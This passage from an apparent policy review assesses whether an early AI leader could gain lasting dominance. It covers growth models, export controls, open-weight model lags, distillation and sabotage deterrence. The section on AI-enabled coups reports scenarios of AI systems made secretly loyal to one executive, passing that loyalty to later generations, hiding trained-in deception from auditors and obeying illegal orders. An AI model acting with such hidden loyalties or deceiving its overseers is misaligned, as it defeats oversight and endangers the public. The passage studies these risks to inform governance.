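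Of the 82 extreme results without self-improvement, 80 came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware and two from the loop between use and improvement. These results took longer to develop than those with self-improvement, which reached the hundredfold gap after about ten years on average. The slower divergence would leave more time to respond.

### When intervention helps

Sytsma then simulated countermeasures by the follower. He took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap and changed their parameters from the moment the leader's income first reached five times the follower's. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced compute and slows its construction of new hardware. At medium strength, this cuts both learning from use and reinvestment by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04. In "ecosystem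 containment", the follower limits where the leader can sell and deploy its AI, for instance through product standards and purchasing rules.

| Policy | Strength | Extreme gap avoided, with self-improvement | Extreme gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
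| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even strong denial usually fails once self-improvement is under way, and where it fails, it delays the extreme result by only 1.3 years on average. If the follower begins strong denial while the gap is still small, it avoids the extreme result in about 25% of the runs with self-improvement, but this share falls quickly as the starting gap grows. Without self-improvement, strong denial works almost equally well across the earlier starting points, while the weaker versions become less effective the later they start. The figures without self-improvement come from only about 80 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

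In these simulations, the follower restricts the leader through controls that limit or delay what the most advanced developer may do. American chip export controls restrict rivals instead, by denying compute to those behind or outside the leading group. If the United States leads, its export controls widen the hardware gap and probably slow copying as well, which pushes the model towards divergence. The 92.8% figure is therefore not evidence for export controls, although they could still prevent dominance by a rival that would otherwise have taken the lead.

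The model also leaves out much that might hold a leader back, including trade in goods, alliances against the leader and military responses. Its rates stay constant, although Sytsma concedes that followers may copy faster when they have more to copy, in which case the gap would become very large and then stop growing. He also assumes that AI can replace a human worker in any job. Relaxing that assumption changes how quickly the lead turns into income, but the lead can still reinforce itself.

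### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with much simpler mathematics. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. AI that could do all mental and physical work would change this, because a country could use its output to build chips and robots, which would supply more labour and so produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy became larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a big acceleration.

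In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts at size Y0, its size at time t is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where k sets how strongly size raises growth. Take k = 0.1 and two economies of size 2 and 1, with time in years. They begin by growing at 20% and 10% a year. After four years the larger has reached 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, so the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 6. At 4.9 years they stand at 100 and about 1.96, a ratio of about 51. The smaller economy has nearly doubled and nobody has attacked it, but it now produces less than 2% of the total.

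The equation gives the larger economy infinite output at five years, so it must stop describing any real economy before then. Davidson's argument only requires growth to become very fast for a time, with output doubling every couple of years or less. He then considers several objections.

Because countries trade, the economy that pulls ahead may be a trading bloc rather than a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely among themselves, their combined economy would be three times as large and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the rest of the world and still outgrow it. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose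 eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%, close to the 70% he gives. The share itself could not rise eightfold from a quarter. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country is self-sufficient, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that the leader might accept the loss. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to leave to get terms of trade that preserved its advantage. Chokepoints in the chip supply chain would therefore reduce a leader's output if it stopped trading, but they wouldn't rule out that choice.

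Davidson finds the objection from diffusion much stronger. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first maker to others by copying, trade, theft or independent discovery. The leader has to invent things, while followers can take its chips apart, train their models on the outputs of its models, or learn from an announcement that something is possible. He thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build when it published a graph showing that o1 did better with more time to compute. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI firms would compete to advise German manufacturers, for example, and many of the new robots would be in Germany.

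How much reverse-engineering helps followers depends on what AI they have. If German engineers had to reverse-engineer a new machine without AI, they might need months, and a leader whose research ran a hundred times faster would have replaced the machine before they finished. If they could rent AI nearly as good as the leader's, they could copy machines nearly as fast as the leader invented them.

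Davidson concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He doubts that the United States would normally make that effort, because it would have to forbid its companies from making profitable sales and exclude other democracies from trade. A small group that had seized the government might make it. But he thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their current export controls on AI chips so that they outgrow authoritarian countries.

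This is a problem for defenders of gatekeeping, because a form of compute gatekeeping would probably cause the dominance they want to prevent. They can answer that power is less concentrated in a bloc of many governments than in a single lab or state. Davidson considers the objection that some members of a bloc could later outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to begin. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them, but a member that made an essential part of every chip might want a stronger guarantee.

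*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to the best AI open to many parties within and between countries. This would reduce the danger by making it harder for one member of a democratic bloc to leave the others behind, but it wouldn't help countries outside the bloc.

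Even an enormous economic lead might be temporary, since the leader will eventually run out of things to invent and others can then catch up. Forethought's essay suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output when collecting the rest became practical might take 90% of that energy and keep its share even after losing its technological lead.

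### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson judges it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might gain one by automating AI research before anyone else, then using its better algorithms and the investment they attracted to buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable regulation.

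The company would then have to turn its lead in mental work into factories and robots before a competitor caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of its own would need nine doublings to pass this, which would bring it to $512 trillion. If it had nine months, its machines would have to double every month. Davidson expected doubling to take about a year soon after human-level AI arrived, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the company might have much better AI by the time the race began, which he thought made success more plausible.

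Compute controls could interrupt this plan early, because a company that cannot buy most of the world's chips will find it harder to keep its monopoly. The controls would have to restrict the most advanced company, which export controls against China don't do. A company is better placed than a country to stop its technology from spreading, since its managers can decline any sale that would help a competitor.

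### Seizing the state that leads

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a route to dominance that doesn't require explosive economic growth. A small group could take over the country that leads in AI and so acquire its lead over everyone else. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey, but sufficiently advanced AI could replace them.

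AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A government might buy military robots in a hurry during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The robots might then obey an illegal order from the head of state.

AI systems could also be made secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive whose AI systems did all the company's research could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation would then pass that loyalty on to the next, until the armed forces bought AI that would side with him in a coup. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors thought the deceptive behaviour that developers could train into a model was still basic and easy to detect. They worried that later models would hide it better, and that outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

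The third risk factor, exclusive access to the most capable AI, is the most closely connected to compute. A few executives or officials might have far better help with hacking, weapons design and political strategy than anyone who could oppose them. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading labs, and a government could merge those that remained. Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between the leader and other labs. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three recent years. In that case, a lab four months behind would be like someone with GPT-2 competing against someone with ChatGPT. The leader could extend its advantage by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

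Some trends work against concentration. In a database of the most expensive models to train, only four groups appear between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty appear after that. Later developers can often match a model at much lower cost, or steal it. Davidson and his co-authors think these trends are weaker than those towards concentration, but they don't measure one against the other. The leads that labs have held are better evidence of whether an early lead lasts than a list of trends.

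A single lab is more dangerous than several, because no outsider has AI good enough to audit it and the whole government may depend on its products. Some danger remains with several labs, since each may have a chief executive with privileged access. A licence that only one project could obtain would therefore raise the risk of a coup, while a duty to report how a lab uses its compute would lower it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such reporting and sharing access to capable AI among several independent parties. They would avoid a single government project unless other dangers made it necessary.

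The report doesn't estimate how likely a coup is. Its scenarios require AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and two of the three risk factors also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily. The report adds to the premise by explaining why such power might last. A ruler with an AI workforce would not need to keep any allies satisfied, and could set AI systems to preserve the regime after his death.

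### When a lead in compute stays a lead in capability

A leader can use these routes only while its AI remains substantially better than everyone else's. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer that keeps spending more on compute will keep that advantage. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a "meek" one on a fixed budget. Improving chips and algorithms give both more effective compute each year, but the frontier developer's grows faster.

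Whether the meek developer, whose compute grows more slowly, catches up with the frontier developer depends on the measure. Under one scaling law, a model needs roughly 90 times as much effective compute to halve its error rate. Suppose both developers' models initially fail at 16% of the steps in some kind of work. In each period, the meek developer's effective compute grows 90-fold, which halves its error rate, and the frontier developer's grows 8,100-fold, which halves its error rate twice. After one period they fail at 8% and 4% of steps, a gap of four percentage points. After three periods they fail at 2% and 0.25%, a gap of less than two points, so the meek developer is catching up when measured by success at a single step.

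But a long task has many steps, and one failure can ruin it. A model that fails at 2% of steps has an even chance of completing about 34 in a row. One that fails at 0.25% has the same chance of completing about 277, eight times as many. Two periods later, the frontier developer's model can complete 32 times as many. The frontier developer's lead is growing when measured by the length of task its model can complete, although the models and their error rates are the same as before.

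Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score out of 100, the gap between developers eventually closes. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Otherwise, some gap remains permanently. For example, suppose one developer's compute grows tenfold a year and another's grows a hundredfold, both starting from 1. After t years, the base-10 logarithms of their compute are t and 2t. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference of about 0.3.

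Export controls can hold a rival behind permanently in some kinds of work but only delay it in others. Writing a convincing fraudulent email requires only a certain level of ability, which a country short of chips will eventually reach if its chips and algorithms keep improving. But where a model's value comes from carrying out ever longer research projects, the controls can keep the gap open.

Neither result settles who would dominate. Power often depends on being better than an opponent, and the mathematics doesn't cover winner-take-all contests. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so weaker chess engines have caught up with stronger ones in games against humans, but the stronger engine still wins when two engines play each other. The theorem also describes the very long run, and the gap usually widens before it narrows. A leader that staged a coup or took most of the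 available resources in the meantime would not lose that power or those resources when the others' test scores caught up.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader first?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if states saw a rival approaching dominance, they would sabotage its AI projects, and that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone from seeking dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a rival's training run, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, since large data centres are easy to damage.

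If they are right, the premise fails for any state with capable enemies, because its enemies would stop it before it finished. But the history they cite is less reassuring. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack took place and both countries built their arsenals.

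Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects to the nuclear comparison because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened, whereas AI development has no equally clear moment. A government would have to decide whether one more month of training justified an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that deterrence works only if rivals can detect dangerous progress and stop it before smarter-than-human AI exists. If recursive self-improvement happens inside a data centre that looks the same from outside, they may not notice in time.

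Sabotage may also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race, partly because deterrence would slow both sides. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impracticable. Missiles would then be the only credible threat, and a crisis over a training run could turn into a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual sabotage a possible default, but stable only while each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more sceptical, and treats the idea that superintelligence would enable a disarming strike as an example of hype about military AI.

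In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of AI deterrence that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. This is a reason to expect attempts at sabotage, but it doesn't show that they would succeed or that each side would judge the other's intentions correctly. The original deterrence proposal tries to reduce the risk of misjudgement by having states announce in advance how they would escalate, open their data centres to inspection and build them far from cities.

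Withholding chips is a less violent way than sabotage to slow a leader in AI, but it has to happen before the chips are delivered. A rival that misses that chance, or never controlled a chokepoint, may have only sabotage left. Foreign sabotage offers little protection against a company or official who uses AI the government already owns to take power at home, because preparations for a coup might look like ordinary government work to foreign intelligence services.

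## What has happened to AI leads so far

Nobody has built transformative AI, so the premise that its first builder could gain lasting dominance has not been directly tested. The closest evidence is the history of leads in existing AI. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a few American labs have taken turns in the lead, and Chinese developers have followed some months behind.

### Leads among the top labs

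Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Another 17 models had taken first place by June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

A lab often overtakes its own model, though, so labs have led for longer than these figures suggest. OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI held first place for more than six months before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in March 2025. OpenAI regained the lead in April with o3 and kept it until at least October with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's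 Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while the margin of error for each ran from about 158 to 170.

Commercial leads have been just as insecure. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described how OpenAI's programming tool Codex had rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's Claude Code, and how corporate buyers were avoiding long contracts so they could switch. By November, OpenAI's newest release, GPT-6.2, ranked second on the index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

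### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the lag of these models behind the best closed ones shows how soon outsiders get something like the leader's abilities. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lag. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current abilities. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because a forward-looking gap requires a forecast. The two can differ a lot. For example, a follower that is six months behind on the backward-looking measure but progresses at half the leader's speed will need a year to reach the leader's current level.

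Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favours the open model, which can pass even if it is probably the weaker of the two. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

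The difference in scores averaged 8 points, which suggests an even longer lead. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the leaders need about seven months to gain 8 points.

Governments also compare models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and how hard they are, then identifies an earlier American model of similar ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made similar comparisons on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its research, includes newer measurements.

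| Follower | Ability tested | When | Lag behind the frontier | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | General | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | General | January–May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | July 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | July 2026 | About 4 months | CAISI |
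| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Open-weight models | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and makers of open-weight models seem to do this more than makers of closed ones. CAISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, a public test of graduate-level science, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The true lags are therefore probably longer than those measured on public benchmarks.

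Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why the choice of test matters. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that this Chinese model rivalled Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking, so its release did little to refute his estimate.

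It is hard to say whether the followers are gaining. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and argue that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1, which opened the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the current era of agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. But three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and six months is about 70% of 8.5, not half. Open models were also still behind the frontier when they matched these two, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been releasing a new model every 51 days on average.

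UK AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. On Epoch's general index, the lag grew from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

### How followers catch up

A follower can read about a new method, hire people who know it, or work it out from hints. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with little public information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute.

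This kind of copying rarely lets a follower catch up. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would use those months to move further ahead. Knowledge also flows towards the leaders. They can read whatever the makers of open models publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

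A follower can save much more by training on a stronger model's outputs, which is loosely called distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, perhaps through an ordinary paid account, and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, this way. By comparison, around 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models.

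Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. R1 scored 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on GPQA, a science test. A model distilled from it, about a fifth of its size (measured by the parameters in use at any moment), scored 93% in mathematics but only 49% in science. Distillation also can't replace the trial-and-error training through which a model learns to handle long tasks. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage without removing it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

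Distillation works only while the leader lets outsiders use its model. In November 2026, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that tighter defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new US limits on the use of overseas data centres, were delaying Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The defences may not hold, because a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the outputs of American models, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train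 homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026).

Followers need chips to serve their users as well as to train their models, and American companies help them with serving. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, notes that China can't make enough advanced chips even for its own companies. But an open-weight model can run on anybody's hardware. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model, and American providers run Chinese models on American chips. This spreads the models and earns money for their developers. It also limits the leader's power over customers, who can switch to a model only some months behind if the leader raises its prices or refuses service.

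### What keeps the leaders ahead

Published estimates of lags compare publicly available models, but a lab may have a better one in house. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it had the model for 114 days before releasing the related Claude Fable 5. With that delay, if a follower released its own model as soon as training ended, a six-month lag between the two releases would mean a lag of nearly ten months between the finished models. The leader could have used its model for research throughout that time.

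Labs can also restrict a finished model to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls on China. In a CAISI test of turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on another set of hacking problems.

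Outsiders can measure spending on compute better than any other advantage. OpenAI disclosed having 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI was therefore using roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The five best-supplied developers, which also include xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media.

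The leaders' share has probably grown since. In May 2026, Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple their compute again during the year, while the world total would about triple. At those rates, the two companies would end 2026 with 20% to 27% of the total. Epoch's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If the two companies still grew as fast as expected, their share would be somewhat higher.

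Some of the growth comes from compute that other labs give up. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. If the two leaders kept quadrupling their compute while the world's only tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, not a forecast, but it suggests how quickly the number of well-supplied labs could fall from several to two.

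### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Many people expect future AI leads to last longer than past ones because of recursive self-improvement. If it were already strong, progress at the frontier should be accelerating. Epoch AI found that the rate of progress on its index nearly doubled in April 2024, around when labs turned to reasoning models. Since September 2024 the index has risen in a nearly straight line. This steady rise is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because an index built from tests has no natural unit and each further point may be harder to gain.

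Labs have better information about their own research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often AI agents succeeded without human help at research tasks its staff gave them in October. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A series of tasks can go only as fast as its slowest task allows, so doubling the success rate doesn't necessarily double the speed of research.

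Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One Gemini 4 model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. But at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He may have been thinking of gains made after the period the report covered, or counting help that had not yet changed the overall pace. The report is still the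 better evidence because it includes measurements.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. In May, Anthropic had written that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, so President Biden's 2023 order would not have required it to report those runs. Kaplan's account suggests that training runs are less of a chokepoint, but he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

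Premise 1 depends mainly on whether AI speeds up the leader's research more than everyone else's. So far followers have been able to rent much of the same AI help, or download a version that is a few months old, but it is difficult for them to run enough of it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, while a junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but a lab with a tenth of its compute couldn't give all its researchers this much help. Epoch AI thought in April that the effect was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and would probably become larger within a few years.

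If it were already large, the followers' lag should be getting longer. In October, Epoch measured lags in hacking at the upper end of the range that the two governments measured in July, but the tests were different, so this could easily be chance.

### From a lead in ordinary AI to a transformative one

The United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, five months before GPT-4 came out, so Epoch's entire record comes from a period with export controls. The seven-month average therefore can't show how far behind Chinese labs would be if they could buy whatever chips they liked, how fast a determined state would catch up without the controls, or how well the controls work.

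The contest among American labs is better evidence about a world without gatekeeping. These labs could buy as many chips as they could afford, and until the government intervened in June 2026 they faced few limits on what they could train or release. No lab pulled away from the others, which counts against the simplest version of premise 1, in which being first is enough. But each of the main American labs had a rich backer or a cloud company willing to supply it. None has come close to obtaining most of the world's chips, so there is little evidence about what would happen if one did.

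A lag of a few months would also matter far more if AI sped up research for the leader alone. If it made everyone's research ten times as fast, today's six-month lag could shrink to a few weeks. Past lags are therefore not enough to predict how much a future lead would matter, because that also depends on whose research AI speeds up.

Leading labs have also helped followers catch up by trying to win customers. They released their models, sold access to them and announced what the models could do. A lab that built transformative AI might earn more by using it than by selling it, and could then keep the model and its existence secret. Followers would lose the outputs they train on and might not know which results were possible.

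## Whom the controls hold back

Premise 2 of the defenders' argument is that compute controls make lasting dominance less likely. Whether a control does this depends on whom it restrains. Export controls restrain rivals, while caps and speed limits for the most advanced developer restrain the leader. A government can also subsidise compute for those who have little, which restrains nobody.

Suppose a leader has 60 units of compute, its main rival has 20, and everyone else combined has 20. A control that halves the rival's supply raises the leader's share from 60% to 67% and its advantage over the rival from 3:1 to 6:1. Capping the leader at 40 units instead lowers its share to 50% and its advantage to 2:1. Giving everyone else another 20 units also lowers the leader's share to 50%, but its advantage over the main rival stays at 3:1.

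Controls on rivals therefore concentrate compute when they take effect, and defending them depends on a forecast of how much the rivals would have grown. If the rival would otherwise have grown to 240 units, or 75% of the total, the controls prevented a greater concentration than they caused. If it would only have caught up, they left compute more concentrated than it would have been without them.

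### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, American export law restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but generally let them rent the same chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping these legal rentals after Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

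The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this route. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that remotely supplies significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Data centres, fabs and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

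Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

Another part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that design chips and have them made abroad. Fabs and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide framework for controlling AI chip exports, which the government never enforced.

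The new rule took effect on publication, with public comments to follow. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that companies with pending sales had 90 days to obtain licences. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

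The rule restrains other countries besides China. A Malaysian cloud company has no prospect of dominating anyone, but it now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. Over time this could give American cloud companies a larger share of the region's compute. The official summary describes no limit on what American labs may train.

### Two futures for the compute gap

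*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, estimates how two American policies would change the compute gap with China. Under a transactional policy, the United States would let Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, it would restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences that let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

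| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip output | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The gap is the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. It therefore includes what Chinese companies rent abroad but leaves out what American companies run abroad, and it does not measure how compute is divided among American labs. The scenarios vary American policy and China's success in expanding its own chip production. They also assume that the government stops smuggling and unregulated rental. This is a demanding assumption, since *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

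American policy matters most if Chinese chipmaking stays weak. In that case, China would have a fifth as much compute as the United States in 2030 under the transactional policy, but only about 6% as much under strict enforcement. If Chinese chipmaking grows strongly, China would have a third as much under the transactional policy and a fifth as much under strict enforcement.

The two policies could also produce the same gap in 2030. It would be fivefold under either a transactional policy with weak Chinese output or strict enforcement with strong Chinese output. So if strict enforcement caused Chinese chipmaking to succeed, the gap in 2030 would be no wider than under the transactional policy, although it would have been wider in the meantime. China would also have a chip industry that American officials could no longer cut off.

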